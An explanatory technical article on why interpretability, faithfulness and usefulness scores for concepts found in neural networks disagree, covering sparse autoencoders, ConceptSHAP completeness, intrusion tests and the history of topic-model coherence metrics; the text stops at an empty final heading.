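# Why interpretability, faithfulness and usefulness scores for concepts disagree

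## What the scores measure and how their rankings are compared

A trained neural network turns an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into an output through many layers of arithmetic, and reading the numbers in those layers directly explains very little. Concept-based interpretability tries to describe the network by looking inside it for properties people already have words for, such as a wheel, French text or a hostile tone. Researchers call these properties concepts. The usual explanation of a network's decision had been a weight for every pixel or word, but few people think in terms of pixels. *On Completeness-Aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks* (Yeh, Kim and colleagues, 2019) motivates the concept-based approach by the way people reason, which is largely by grouping similar examples.

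A discovery method returns a concept set, meaning all the concepts it found in one network or one layer. Different methods return different sets for the same network, and there is usually no known correct set to compare them with, so researchers score the sets. Some scores measure whether a person can tell what each concept means. Others measure whether the network relies on the concepts, or whether the set helps with a task such as removing dangerous knowledge from a model. These scores often rank the same sets differently, and the ones that are easy to compute turn out to be poor predictors of the ones that take more work. How much this matters depends on how each score works.

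### Activations, directions and dictionaries

For every input, each layer of a network produces a vector of numbers called an activation. A vector with $p$ entries is a point in $p$-dimensional space, and most work on concepts assumes that a concept corresponds to a direction in that space. The further an activation extends along the direction, the more strongly the concept is present.

A concept's direction is easy to find with labeled examples. Researchers collect activations for inputs that show the concept and inputs that don't, then train a linear classifier, called a probe, to tell them apart. *Human-Centered Concept Explanations for Neural Networks* (Yeh, Kim and Ravikumar, 2022) describes using the vector perpendicular to the probe's dividing plane as the concept's direction. This method finds only concepts that someone has already thought to look for.

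Discovery without labels starts from the activations alone. Stack the activations of $n$ inputs into a matrix $A$ with $n$ rows, and look for two simpler matrices whose product comes close to it:

$$A \approx UV^{\top}$$

Each column of $V$ is a concept direction, and $V$ as a whole is the dictionary. Each row of $U$ lists how much of each direction to add to reconstruct one input's activation. *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation* (Fel, Boutin et al., 2023) showed that the popular discovery methods all minimize the same squared error, $\lVert A - UV^{\top} \rVert_F^2$, and differ in the constraints they place on $U$ and $V$. *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones* (2025) starts from the same view.

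In k-means clustering, each row of $U$ has a single 1 and zeros elsewhere, so each activation belongs to exactly one concept, the center of its cluster. A picture of a rabbit on grass has to count as either rabbit or grass. Principal component analysis (PCA) requires the directions in $V$ to be at right angles and chooses those along which the activations vary most. No other dictionary of the same size gives a smaller squared error, but PCA can miss concepts that hardly vary, such as a dog's head that appears in every dog picture. Non-negative matrix factorization (NMF) allows no negative numbers in either matrix, so it can build an activation only by adding parts together.

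Most of the recent work uses sparse autoencoders (SAEs), small networks trained to rewrite activations as sums of a few directions from a large dictionary. For an activation $x$, the basic SAE computes

$$h = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_E x + b_E), \qquad \hat{x} = W_D h + b_D$$

where training sets the matrices $W_E$ and $W_D$ and the vectors $b_E$ and $b_D$, and ReLU replaces every negative number with zero. The entries of $h$ are the latents, and each column of $W_D$ is the direction that belongs to one latent. There are usually far more latents than entries in $x$. Training minimizes

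$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert h \rVert_1$$

The left-hand term is the squared error between the activation and its reconstruction $\hat{x}$. The right-hand term is a penalty equal to a constant $\lambda$ times the sum of the latents' values. A larger $\lambda$ sets more latents to zero and makes the reconstruction worse. Some newer variants drop the penalty and keep only the $k$ largest latents.

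Single neurons tend to respond to several unrelated things, and researchers hope that a latent in a sparse code will stand for just one. The training objective doesn't guarantee this because it has no term for meaning, so someone has to test afterward whether a latent matches anything a person would recognize.

### Scores for how well the dictionary copies the network

Sparsity has the simplest score. L0 is the number of latents that are active on an input, averaged over many inputs:

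$$L_0 = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \#\{\,j : h_j(x_i) \neq 0\,\}$$

A lower L0 means a sparser code. The training loss penalizes the sum of the latents instead of L0 because L0 changes in jumps and so has no useful gradient for training.

Squared error is one way to score reconstruction, but a small error may fall on exactly the part of the activation that the network needs. For language models, researchers therefore also put the reconstruction back into the network and check how well it still predicts the next word. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, a suite of eight evaluations for SAEs, define loss recovered as

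$$\frac{H^{*} - H_0}{H_{\text{orig}} - H_0}$$

Here $H_{\text{orig}}$ is the prediction loss of the unmodified model, $H^{*}$ is the loss with the reconstruction in place of the activation, and $H_0$ is the loss with the activation set to zero. A value of 1 means the replacement left the loss unchanged, and 0 means the reconstruction did no better than zeroing the activation.

Neither reconstruction quality nor L0 measures whether an SAE helps people understand a model. Karvonen and colleagues point out that an SAE with unlimited latents and an L0 of 1 could in theory reconstruct every activation perfectly by giving each one its own latent, yet offer no insight.

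### Completeness and importance

Completeness, in the sense that Yeh and colleagues gave the word, is about whether the concepts are enough to make the network's decisions. For each input one computes how far the activation extends along every concept direction and sets small values to zero. These are the input's concept scores. A small extra network $g$, with 500 hidden units in their experiments, learns to turn the concept scores back into an activation, and the original network's remaining layers make a prediction from that. Then

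$$\eta = \frac{\text{acc}_{\text{concepts}} - a_r}{\text{acc}_{\text{full}} - a_r}$$

where $\text{acc}_{\text{concepts}}$ is the best accuracy that any choice of $g$ achieves from the concept scores alone, $\text{acc}_{\text{full}}$ is the accuracy of the full network and $a_r$ is the accuracy of guessing. Because $g$ is free to do its best, $\eta$ measures what somebody could recover from the concepts. That may be more than the network itself draws from them.

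Their own example makes clear that completeness belongs to the set. Take a network whose output depends on $m$ on/off features and flips whenever any one of them flips. The full set of $m$ concepts has a completeness of 1. Leave out a single concept and the rest predict no better than a coin toss, so completeness drops to 0, although every remaining concept is correct. (SAEBench uses the same word for something else, namely whether a small group of latents captures the whole of one concept.)

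Importance is a score for a single concept. Fel and colleagues explain the need for it with a picture of a St. Bernard: a "grass" concept may be necessary to reproduce the activation, while the classifier could name the breed perfectly well without it. The plainest measure removes the concept and watches the output. If $y(u)$ is the network's output when its later layers receive $uV^{\top}$, and $u_{-j}$ is the same list of coefficients with the $j$-th set to zero, then

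$$I_j = y(u) - y(u_{-j})$$

Other versions include the TCAV score, from early work with labeled concepts, and ConceptSHAP, which Yeh and colleagues introduced. The TCAV score is the share of a class's examples whose class score rises when the activation moves slightly in the concept's direction. ConceptSHAP averages how much a concept adds to completeness over all subsets of the other concepts.

These versions can disagree with each other. In a classifier of film reviews, Yeh and colleagues found one concept made of direct insults ("worst", "awful") and another of milder complaints ("not", "doesn't"). Appending typical insults to test reviews lowered the average prediction from 0.516 to 0.103, while appending the milder phrases lowered it only to 0.364. Yet the milder concept had the higher ConceptSHAP value, 0.306 against 0.280. They guess that the milder concept helps with weakly negative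 reviews, which the insults don't explain.

Other scores evaluate the importance ranking itself. Fel and colleagues set the concepts to zero one after another, most important first, and measure the area under the curve of the network's output, so lower is better. *FACE* (2025) runs nearly the same test on accuracy but reports the area over the curve, so higher is better, and one of the two scores has to be reversed before they can be compared. *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) adds a control that checks whether removing the top concepts hurts performance more than removing the same number at random.

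### Interpretability scores

An interpretability score replaces the human reader with a language model. In the version from SAEBench, a model receives texts that activate a latent, with the activating words highlighted, and writes a description of what they share. A model acting as judge then receives the description and a shuffled set of 14 new texts, and predicts which of them activate the latent. The score is the share of correct predictions:

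$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} \mathbf{1}[\hat{y}_m = y_m]$$

with $y_m$ equal to 1 if text $m$ really activates the latent and 0 if not, and $\hat{y}_m$ the judge's prediction. The result for an SAE is an average over a sample of 1,000 latents.

Ten of the 14 texts are drawn at random, and the other four activate the latent. If none of the random texts activates it, a judge that always answers "no" scores 10/14, or about 0.71, so an interpretability score of 0.75 is only slightly better than this baseline.

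Coherence, the broader quality behind this score, is how far the inputs that activate a concept seem to people to share one meaning. Paulo and Belrose (2025) test it with an intruder task in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*. A person or a language model sees four texts that activate a latent and one that does not, and has to pick out the odd one, with a 20% chance of guessing right. The latent's score is the share of correct picks. The design comes from a 2009 word-intrusion study of topic models.

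*Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) applies the task beyond text, to a model of protein structure, and counts a latent as interpretable if accuracy is at least 50%. Its code also includes a looser criterion, accuracy better than chance at the 5% level, which 61 of the 141 tested latents meet. The number of latents counted as interpretable therefore depends a good deal on the threshold.

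Both kinds of test concern only the inputs that activate a latent. Paulo and Belrose note that scoring descriptions by how well they predict activations is entirely correlational and may miss the latent's effect on the model's output. For example, a latent could be active only on French text, yet changing it could leave the model's French unaffected.

### Faithfulness and usefulness

Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, define faithfulness as the extent to which an explanation accurately represents the model's behavior for a particular input. They write about explanations that single out parts of an input, such as the words behind a verdict. Two common criteria for these start from the score $s(x)$ that the model gives its own prediction:

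$$\text{sufficiency} = s(x) - s(x^{R}), \qquad \text{comprehensiveness} = s(x) - s(x^{\setminus R})$$

$x^{R}$ is the input with only the selected words kept, and $x^{\setminus R}$ is the input with those words deleted. A faithful explanation should have a low sufficiency value, because the selected words alone are enough for the prediction, and a high comprehensiveness value, because deleting them weakens the prediction.

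A review might call a film awful in one line and dreadful in the next. An explanation that selects only "awful" scores very well on sufficiency, because that word alone is enough for the model to predict a bad review. It scores very poorly on comprehensiveness, because the model still predicts a bad review from "dreadful" after "awful" is deleted. Shanklin and colleagues show that the two criteria can rank a pair of explanations in opposite orders. They attribute the disagreement to choices that the word "faithful" leaves open, and they don't think better measurement would remove it. Both criteria can be applied to concepts by keeping or removing concepts instead of words, and the ambiguity presumably carries over with them.

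Usefulness is how well a concept set performs a stated task compared with the best method that doesn't use the set. A set of latents that detects spam with 90% accuracy is not useful for that task if an ordinary probe on the raw activations reaches 95%.

Classification is one such task, and researchers often test it by training a probe on only the few latents whose activations differ most between examples with and without the concept. Another is steering, which means adding a multiple of a concept's direction to the activations while a model writes, to push the text toward that concept. A third is unlearning, which means removing a model's knowledge of one subject while leaving the rest intact. To do this with an SAE, researchers pick latents that are active on the unwanted subject and rarely elsewhere, and set them to negative values whenever they activate.

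A faithful account of a network may not help with any task people want done. A concept can also be useful without being faithful, since a direction may make a model write French even if the model doesn't rely on that direction when it writes French unprompted.

### What goes into each score

| Score | What it describes | What goes into it |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | the whole set | the latents' values and nothing else |
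| Loss recovered | the whole set | the network's predictions with the reconstruction in place |
| Completeness | the whole set | the accuracy of predictions from the concept scores |
| Importance | one concept | the network's output with and without the concept |
| Interpretability score | one latent, then an average | texts, and a language model's predictions about them |
| Intruder test | one latent, then an average | texts, and the judgment of a person or a language model |
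| Steering, unlearning | a few chosen latents | what the altered model writes or answers |

The differences in the table are enough to produce different rankings even without noise and when the scores work as intended. If a researcher deletes from a concept set every latent that the judge model finds hard to describe, the average interpretability score goes up. Completeness cannot, in principle, go up, because the remaining concepts carry no more information than the full set did. It may fall a long way, depending on what the deleted latents were doing.

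### Comparing two rankings

Loss recovered and a judge's accuracy come in different units, so it makes little sense to subtract one from the other. What researchers can compare is the order in which two scores put the same items. The usual measure is Kendall's tau. Go through every pair of items, check whether both scores put the same one ahead, and compute

$$\tau = \frac{\text{pairs that agree} - \text{pairs that disagree}}{\text{all pairs}}$$

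In an invented example, four concept sets rank A, B, C, D by completeness and B, A, D, C by coherence. The two rankings agree on four of the six pairs, because both put A and B ahead of C and D. They disagree on the order of A and B and on the order of C and D, so tau is (4 − 2)/6 = 0.33.

A tau of 1 means the two orders are identical, and −1 means one is the exact reverse of the other. At 0, as many pairs agree as disagree, and knowing one order doesn't help in guessing the other. When there are no ties, the share of pairs that agree is $(1+\tau)/2$, so a tau of 0.33 means that about two-thirds agree. In *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) ranked 90 SAEs by interpretability and by steering and got 0.298 with a version of tau that corrects for ties. This means that roughly 65% of the 4,005 pairs agree, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

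The number of items matters as much as the coefficient. Four sets can be ranked in 24 orders, and 9 of those have a tau of 0.33 or more with any fixed order, so the invented result above would not be evidence of a real link between completeness and coherence.

Spearman's rho is the other common measure. It replaces each score by its rank and computes the ordinary correlation between the ranks. Without ties this comes to

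$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

where $d_i$ is the difference between an item's two ranks and $n$ is the number of items. In the example every set moves by one place, so rho is 1 − 24/60 = 0.6. The same two orders give 0.33 on one measure and 0.6 on the other, which is worth remembering when figures from different papers stand side by side. Paulo and Belrose, for instance, report a rho of 0.85 between human and language-model results on the intruder task. That is strong agreement, but they were ranking 56 latents, not whole SAEs, and the figure can't go straight up against the 0.298 of Wang and colleagues.

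Complete reversals do occur. Fel and colleagues ran PCA, NMF and k-means on three image classifiers, using ten classes of images. These are their results for one of the classifiers, ResNet50:

| Method | Reconstruction error (lower is better) | Share of coefficients at zero (higher is sparser) | Instability across subsets of the data (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PCA | 0.54 | 0.00 | 0.38 |
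| NMF | 0.57 | 0.44 | 0.14 |
| k-means | 0.66 | 0.95 | 0.08 |

The order by reconstruction is PCA, NMF, k-means. The order by sparsity and by stability is the reverse, giving a tau of −1 with reconstruction in both cases. With three items, a full reversal would happen by chance one time in six, but the orders are the same on the other two classifiers. For sparsity, the constraints that define the methods largely determine the order, because k-means allows only one concept per activation and PCA has no reason to set anything to zero. Fel and colleagues chose NMF, which comes second in every column, for the rest of their work as the best compromise.

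## Topic models: predictive fit against human judgement

Researchers found a reversal of this kind in 2009 in topic models, which are much simpler than neural networks. A topic model finds a set number of themes in a collection of unlabelled documents. Each theme, or topic, is a list of probabilities, one for every word in the vocabulary, and each document is a mixture of topics. In a fifty-topic model of *New York Times* articles, one topic gives high probability to "play", "film", "movie" and "theater", and another to "computer", "technology", "phone" and "internet". An article about downloading films would be a mixture of both.

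The probability of a word $w$ in a document $d$ adds up the contributions of all $K$ topics:

$$p(w \mid d) = \sum_{z=1}^{K} p(w \mid z)\, p(z \mid d)$$

A topic model uses the same kind of factorization as $A \approx UV^{\top}$, with the topic proportions $p(z \mid d)$ in place of the coefficients in $U$ and the word probabilities $p(w \mid z)$ in place of the directions in $V$.

No collection of documents comes with a correct list of topics, so researchers judged a topic model by how well it predicted documents it wasn't fitted to. They set some documents aside, fitted the model to the rest, and computed the average log-probability the model gave to the words in the documents they had set aside. This is the held-out likelihood (perplexity is the same quantity on another scale). It needs no human readers and can be used to compare very different models or choose the number of topics. But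 it depends only on each word's total probability, summed over topics, so two models with quite different topics can give every word the same probability and get the same score.

Predictive fit was an odd way to judge topic models, because their users mostly read the topics. Papers would print a few good-looking topics without testing them further. *Reading Tea Leaves* (Chang, Boyd-Graber and colleagues, 2009) used human subjects to test whether the topics made sense.

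### The two intrusion tasks

Chang and colleagues fitted three models that make different assumptions about how documents mix topics. Probabilistic latent semantic indexing (pLSI) fits each document's mixture separately and assumes nothing about it. Latent Dirichlet allocation (LDA) treats the proportions of different topics as nearly independent, and the correlated topic model (CTM) allows some topics to appear together more often than others. The texts were 8,447 *New York Times* articles from 1987 to 2007 and 10,000 Wikipedia articles. They removed proper nouns because the tasks required too much encyclopedic knowledge in early trials. They fitted each model to each collection with 50, 100 and 150 topics, which gave 18 fitted models.

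In the word-intrusion task, a person sees six words in random order and picks the one that doesn't belong. Five are the most probable words of one topic. The sixth, the intruder, has a low probability in that topic but a high probability in another, so that it doesn't stand out just by being rare. Nearly everyone picks "apple" from "dog, cat, horse, apple, pig, cow", but people guess when the words share no theme, as in "car, teacher, platypus, agile, blue, Zaire". The score, called model precision, is the share of people who find the intruder, and guessing gives one in six.

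The topic-intrusion task tests the link between topics and documents. A person reads a document's title and first few sentences, then sees four topics, each as a list of its eight most probable words. Three are the topics with the highest proportions in that document, and the fourth is a random topic with a low proportion. The person picks the topic that doesn't fit. If $\hat\theta_{*}$ is the proportion that the model gives to the true intruder and $\hat\theta_{s}$ the proportion it gives to the topic that person $s$ picked, the score averages over the $S$ people:

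$$\text{topic log odds} = \frac{1}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S}\left(\log \hat\theta_{*} - \log \hat\theta_{s}\right)$$

The best possible score is 0. Someone who rejects a topic to which the model assigns a high proportion of the document lowers the score a lot. For example, if the true intruder has a proportion of 0.001 and the rejected topic has 0.1, that person contributes about −4.6.

Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid jobs, did both tasks. Eight workers did each job of ten tasks, for between 7 and 15 cents.

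### Better prediction, worse topics

These are the average log-probabilities per word on the 20% of documents that the models hadn't seen. Values closer to zero are better, and the best value in each row is in bold.

| Collection | Topics | LDA | CTM | pLSI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *New York Times* | 50 | **−7.3214** | −7.3335 | −7.3384 |
| *New York Times* | 100 | −7.2761 | **−7.2647** | −7.2834 |
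| *New York Times* | 150 | −7.2477 | −7.2467 | **−7.2382** |
| Wikipedia | 50 | **−7.5257** | −7.5332 | −7.5378 |
| Wikipedia | 100 | −7.4629 | **−7.4385** | −7.4748 |
| Wikipedia | 150 | −7.4266 | **−7.3872** | −7.4355 |

CTM has the best likelihood in three of the six settings and the best predictive rank in five. Predictive rank is the average position of the words that occur when the model sorts the whole vocabulary by probability. The differences in likelihood are small. The largest one between LDA and CTM, on Wikipedia with 150 topics, means CTM gave the average word about 4% more probability than LDA did, assuming natural logarithms.

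The models ranked differently when people judged the topics than they did on predictive fit. LDA did best at word intrusion in most settings and CTM did worst overall, while pLSI's scores fell as the number of topics grew. LDA and pLSI also generally beat CTM at topic intrusion. Some individual topics were excellent, such as "artist, exhibition, gallery, museum, painting". In another LDA topic, seven of the eight workers picked "taxis" as the word that didn't belong in a list of political words, although the model had assigned it to the topic.

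The reversal was not uniform. At 50 topics LDA had a better likelihood than CTM on both collections, so higher human scores for LDA agree with the likelihoods there. The clear reversals come from models with more topics. Chang and colleagues also plotted the human scores against likelihood and fitted a trend line for each model. For word intrusion the lines slope downward, but each one rests on three points per collection. For topic intrusion the scores of LDA and pLSI hardly changed with the number of topics, and only CTM's fell as its likelihood rose. The study used eight workers per topic, whereas *Is Automated Topic Model Evaluation Broken?* (Hoyle, Goel and colleagues, 2021) calculated that detecting differences between models takes at least fifteen. It is fairly safe to say that a better likelihood didn't bring better topics, but the evidence that it brought worse ones is weaker.

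The result doesn't seem to depend on the intrusion task. In *Machine Reading Tea Leaves*, Lau, Newman and Baldwin (2014) had other workers rate the same topics on a three-point scale. Averaged over each model's topics, the ratings correlated with the word-intrusion scores at 0.90 on Wikipedia and 0.92 on the news articles.

### Why the two can disagree

Likelihood depends on every word of every unseen document, while a person tries to name what a handful of words share. Suppose a model splits a topic about court cases into two because two groups of reporters phrase their stories differently. Prediction improves slightly, but a reader sees two word lists with no obvious difference between them. Chang and colleagues suspect something similar, that as models get more topics, the topics become finer and people find them less useful. They also found that topics did worse with people when their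 words had many dictionary senses (a rank correlation of −0.235). An ambiguous word does not lower the likelihood if the model gives it the right probability.

Chang and colleagues suggest that CTM's low score may come partly from the test. CTM finds topics that are related to each other, so the intruder for one topic may come from a closely related topic and be hard to spot. For pLSI they suggest overfitting, because its number of parameters grows with the number of documents. But overfitting should hurt both prediction and the topics, so it can't explain why one would improve as the other gets worse.

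### Automated coherence replaces the crowd

Paying workers for every new model was slow and expensive, so researchers looked for a formula that would stand in for them. The one that caught on is normalized pointwise mutual information (NPMI), which measures how much more often two words occur near each other than they would by chance:

$$\text{NPMI}(w_i, w_j) = \frac{\log \dfrac{P(w_i, w_j)}{P(w_i)\,P(w_j)}}{-\log P(w_i, w_j)}$$

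The probabilities in NPMI are the shares of short text windows from a large reference collection, such as Wikipedia, that contain a given word or pair of words. The windows are often ten words long. If two words each appear in 1% of the windows and appear together in 0.5%, their NPMI is log 50 divided by −log 0.005, or about 0.74. Words that occur independently get 0. A topic's coherence is the sum or average of the NPMI values for all pairs of its top words.

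Lau and colleagues compared NPMI, a topic coherence score, with human judgements on the 2009 data. For whole models, NPMI correlated with the human ratings at 0.90 on Wikipedia and 0.98 on news. For single topics, it correlated with the ratings at only 0.64 and 0.74, and with word intrusion results at 0.56 and 0.63. Averaging over many topics evens out the errors, so a score can be good at ranking models but mediocre at identifying bad topics. The whole-model correlations also come from only nine models per collection, all of the same three types.

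The human tests also disagreed about some individual topics. Workers rated "business, company, corporation, cluster, loch, shareholder" as nearly perfect without the intruder, but only a quarter had found the intruder, because "loch" looked more out of place. Everybody found the intruder in "choice, count, give, i.e., simply, unionist", although the remaining words got one of the lowest ratings, so a topic can get a perfect intruder score without making much sense.

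Because NPMI correlated highly with human judgement for whole models, it became the standard way to show that a new method was better. Later methods, called neural topic models, use neural networks, often with ready-made numerical representations of words. Hoyle and colleagues reviewed forty papers that proposed such models. All forty claimed more coherent topics than earlier methods, but none had asked people to judge the topics.

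Hoyle and colleagues compared LDA with two neural models, D-VAE and ETM, on Wikipedia and *New York Times* articles, with fifty topics per model. D-VAE had clearly the highest NPMI, followed by LDA. The human scores differed much less. D-VAE did better at word intrusion, LDA got better ratings, and the average ratings all lay between 2.5 and 2.8 out of 3. For single topics, the rank correlation between NPMI and the human scores was between 0.17 and 0.48, depending on the task and the reference collection. Hoyle and colleagues also drew random sets of fifty topics and treated each set as a model's output. Between 31% and 48% of the significant NPMI differences between two sets corresponded to no meaningful difference in human scores. For the best alternative formula, the proportion was about one in five.

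One cause of the disagreement is that NPMI is high for obscure words that always occur together. A D-VAE topic of stock-report abbreviations ("inc, 6mo, earns, otc, rev, qtr") had an NPMI of 0.56 and a human rating of 1.6. The topic "medicaid, medicare, hospitals, welfare, uninsured, patients" had an NPMI of 0.13 and a rating of 2.8. Workers said they knew the words more than 90% of the time for LDA but only 70% for D-VAE. Excluding the unfamiliar cases raised D-VAE's human ratings, but NPMI still overstated the differences between models.

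Researchers only partly changed how they evaluated topic models. *BERTopic* (2022), which introduced a popular method that clusters documents, reported NPMI but acknowledged that its link with human judgment might not hold for neural models. *A Survey on Neural Topic Models* (2024) still recommended automated coherence, saying it can agree with human evaluation. It also recommended $C_V$, a measure built from NPMI that had agreed better with human judgment in earlier tests.

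In *When Numbers Tell Half the Story*, Prouteau, Lareau and colleagues (2026) tested $C_V$ on a specialized collection of 16,917 articles from philosophy of science journals. Five philosophy students did the word-intrusion task for six methods, each run with roughly 10, 25 and 50 topics.

| Method | Place by $C_V$ | Place by word intrusion |
|---|---|---|
| Top2Vec | 1 | 6 |
| CFMF | 2 | 5 |
| CFMF-emb | 3 | 2 |
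| NMF | 4 | 3 |
| BERTopic | 5 | 1 |
| LDA | 6 | 4 |

Students found the intruder 90% of the time in BERTopic's topics and 69% of the time in Top2Vec's. The two rankings of the six methods agree on only four of the fifteen pairs, a Kendall's tau of −0.47. Two random rankings would be at least this reversed about one time in seven, and the confidence intervals on the human scores are wide. Intruders were harder to spot when their meaning was close to the topic's, but correcting for this did not change the methods' order.

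Doogan and Buntine objected in *Topic Model or Topic Twaddle?* that judging word lists differs from what users do with topics. *ProxAnn* (Hoyle, Calvo-Bartolomé and colleagues, 2025) uses a task closer to what users do. A person reads seven documents and fifteen keywords from a topic, writes a label for it, and then judges how well seven further documents fit the label. A topic is good if these judgments follow the model's own ranking of the documents. Across 24 topics per collection, the tau between NPMI's ranking of the topics and the human results was between −0.18 and 0.01, which is little or no relation. LDA, by then about twenty years old, did at least as well as the two newer models.

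Language models were better substitutes for human judgement than NPMI in that study. The best reached a tau of 0.51, though most stayed below 0.4. These correlations are modest, but a single person compared with the average of the others reached only 0.09 to 0.41. The form of the question matters here too. Stammbach, Zouhar and colleagues found in *Revisiting Automated Topic Model Evaluation with Large Language Models* that language models were better at rating word sets than at finding intruders.

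### What carries over to concepts in neural networks

A concept set resembles a topic model, with reconstruction error in place of held-out likelihood and the texts that activate a latent in place of a topic's top words. *Model Directions, Not Words* (2025) builds topics from SAE latents and scores them with the intrusion task, using a language model as the judge. When Paulo and Belrose gave people the task with whole snippets of text, participants found the intruder 65% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. They found it 78% of the time when the snippets came from the strongest tenth of a latent's activations. Top-word lists may therefore make topics look more coherent than they are, because a theme is easiest to see at the top of a list.

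Intruder detection has the same weaknesses when it is used on sparse autoencoder latents as when it is used on topics. In the protein-model trials of *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders*, the supposed intruder also activated the tested latent in 5.8% of trials. The judge was right in 48% of trials where the number of highlighted positions set the intruder apart, and in 32% of the others.

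The language models now used as judges may have the same problem as NPMI. Researchers checked NPMI on LDA and its relatives, then relied on it for models of another kind, where it no longer agreed well with human judgements. Paulo and Belrose found a close match between human and language-model results on four SAEs of the same design, all trained on one small language model. That match may not hold for a different design or a much larger network.

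Faithfulness has no real counterpart in topic models, because a topic model describes a collection of documents and there is no separate computation that its topics could misdescribe. A neural network computes its outputs whether or not anybody extracts concepts from it, so a concept can be coherent and still misdescribe that computation. A topic is also just its list of word probabilities, so someone who reads its top words is looking at the topic itself, whereas the texts used to interpret a latent are only evidence about a direction.

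## Concepts from image classifiers and early language-model work

Researchers can check the concepts from a neural network against the network's decisions, which they could not do with topic models. Much of the early work used image classifiers. Yeh and colleagues took the structure of their method from topic models, with each patch of an image expressing a few concepts and the mixture of concepts determining the label. They also used both people and formulas to score several sets of concepts on images they had made, so they knew which concepts were correct.

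### Clear concepts that don't matter

Each image contained up to fifteen kinds of colored shapes. A classifier had to predict fifteen labels for each image, and every label depended only on which of the first five kinds were present. For example, one label applied when an image contained shape 2 or shape 3 but not both. The ideal concept set therefore consisted of the first five shapes.

Yeh and colleagues took five concepts from each of five methods. They ran PCA and k-means on the activations of image patches. The earlier method ACE (Automatic Concept Extraction) also uses k-means on activations, but it makes more clusters than it needs and keeps those with the best TCAV scores. ACE-SP applies ACE to superpixels, which are irregular segments of similar-looking pixels, instead of square patches.

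The fifth method was their own, which later papers call ConceptSHAP after the importance score that comes with it. It looks for directions $c_1, \dots, c_m$ whose concept scores are enough for the classifier to predict the right labels, so it optimizes completeness directly. To keep the concepts readable, it adds another term to the objective:

$$R(c) = \frac{\lambda_1}{mK}\sum_{k=1}^{m}\sum_{x \in T_k} \phi(x)\cdot c_k \;-\; \frac{\lambda_2}{m(m-1)}\sum_{j \neq k} c_j \cdot c_k$$

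Here $\phi(x)$ is the activation of patch $x$, and $T_k$ is the set of the $K$ patches closest to concept $k$. The weight $\lambda_1$ rewards concepts that lie near their closest patches, and $\lambda_2$ penalizes concepts that resemble one another.

Twenty graduate students judged two methods each, so each method had eight judges. For each concept, the students saw the ten closest patches and picked the shape the patches had most in common. Yeh and colleagues counted how many of the five relevant shapes each student named and how many answers matched the most common answer. They also computed an alignment score without human judges, which measures how accurately the best-matching concept separates images with a relevant shape from images without it.

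| Method | Relevant shapes named (of 5) | Answers matching the majority (of 5) | Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConceptSHAP | 5.00 | 5.00 | 0.98 |
| PCA | 3.88 | 4.38 | 0.88 |
| k-means | 3.75 | 4.75 | 0.86 |
| ACE | 3.00 | 4.63 | 0.74 |
| ACE-SP | 2.75 | 4.75 | not computed |

Among the four rivals, PCA's concepts led people to the most relevant shapes but produced the least agreement, while ACE-SP had the fewest relevant shapes and tied for the most agreement. The two measures ranked only one of the six pairs of rivals in the same order. But the differences in agreement are tiny. Of the 40 answers for each method, 35 matched the majority for PCA and 38 for ACE-SP. A safer conclusion is that agreement was high for every method and differed little between the methods that found three relevant shapes and the one that found all five.

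The other methods failed in different ways. ACE returned the same shape for two of its five concepts, and one of the k-means concepts had nothing to do with the relevant shapes. People could easily name such concepts, but each one took the place of a relevant shape, which lowered completeness. One PCA concept was incoherent because it showed two shapes in all ten patches. PCA has the smallest reconstruction error, but this doesn't guarantee the highest completeness. Yeh and colleagues prove that it would under very strict conditions, including that the later layers preserve distances. In real networks, those layers can turn a small error in the activations into a different prediction.

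ConceptSHAP also had the highest completeness of all the methods, both on the shapes and on photographs of 50 kinds of animals. This is expected because it optimizes completeness, and its completeness was much lower without that part of the objective. The user study isn't fully independent of the objective either, because the $\lambda_1$ term pulls each concept toward its closest patches, which are the patches the students saw.

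Yeh and colleagues also varied the weights one at a time. On the shapes, completeness and alignment both stayed above 0.93 for any $\lambda_1$ or $\lambda_2$ between 0.05 and 0.3. On the animal photographs, which needed much larger weights, completeness stayed above 0.9 for weights between 2 and 20. They recommend the largest weights that keep completeness high, usually above 0.95. Within these ranges, favoring readable concepts reduced completeness only slightly. But they didn't repeat the user study at other weights, so the curves don't show whether people found the concepts any clearer. The penalty on similar concepts also didn't eliminate repetition. Of the 70 concepts from the animal photographs, 17 were near-duplicates, which Yeh and colleagues removed afterward.

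### How ConceptSHAP divides the credit

The importance score divides a set's completeness $\eta$ among its concepts. For a set $C$ of $m$ concepts, the value of concept $c_i$ is

$$s_i = \sum_{S \subseteq C \setminus \{c_i\}} \frac{(m-|S|-1)!\,|S|!}{m!}\,\big[\eta(S \cup \{c_i\}) - \eta(S)\big]$$

The fraction is the probability that exactly the concepts in $S$ come before $c_i$ when the concepts are added in random order. In the network whose output flips whenever any one of $m$ features flips, completeness stays at 0 until the last concept is added and then jumps to 1. Each concept comes last in $1/m$ of the orders, so each gets a score of $1/m$. The TCAV score uses only the slope of the output in a concept's direction, and Yeh and colleagues point out that it might miss these concepts altogether.

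The ConceptSHAP values should add up to the completeness of the whole set of concepts. In the film-review classifier that completeness was 0.97, but the four published values add up to only 0.90, perhaps because Yeh and colleagues approximate them by regression. The two positive concepts show the same mismatch as the insults and the milder complaints. Appending outright praise ("excellent", "wonderful", "perfect") to test reviews raised the average prediction by 0.16. Appending phrases from a vaguer concept, whose most frequent words are "movies", "like" and "see", raised it by only 0.08. Yet the vaguer concept has the higher ConceptSHAP value, 0.174 against 0.141.

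### One concept that covers the whole dog

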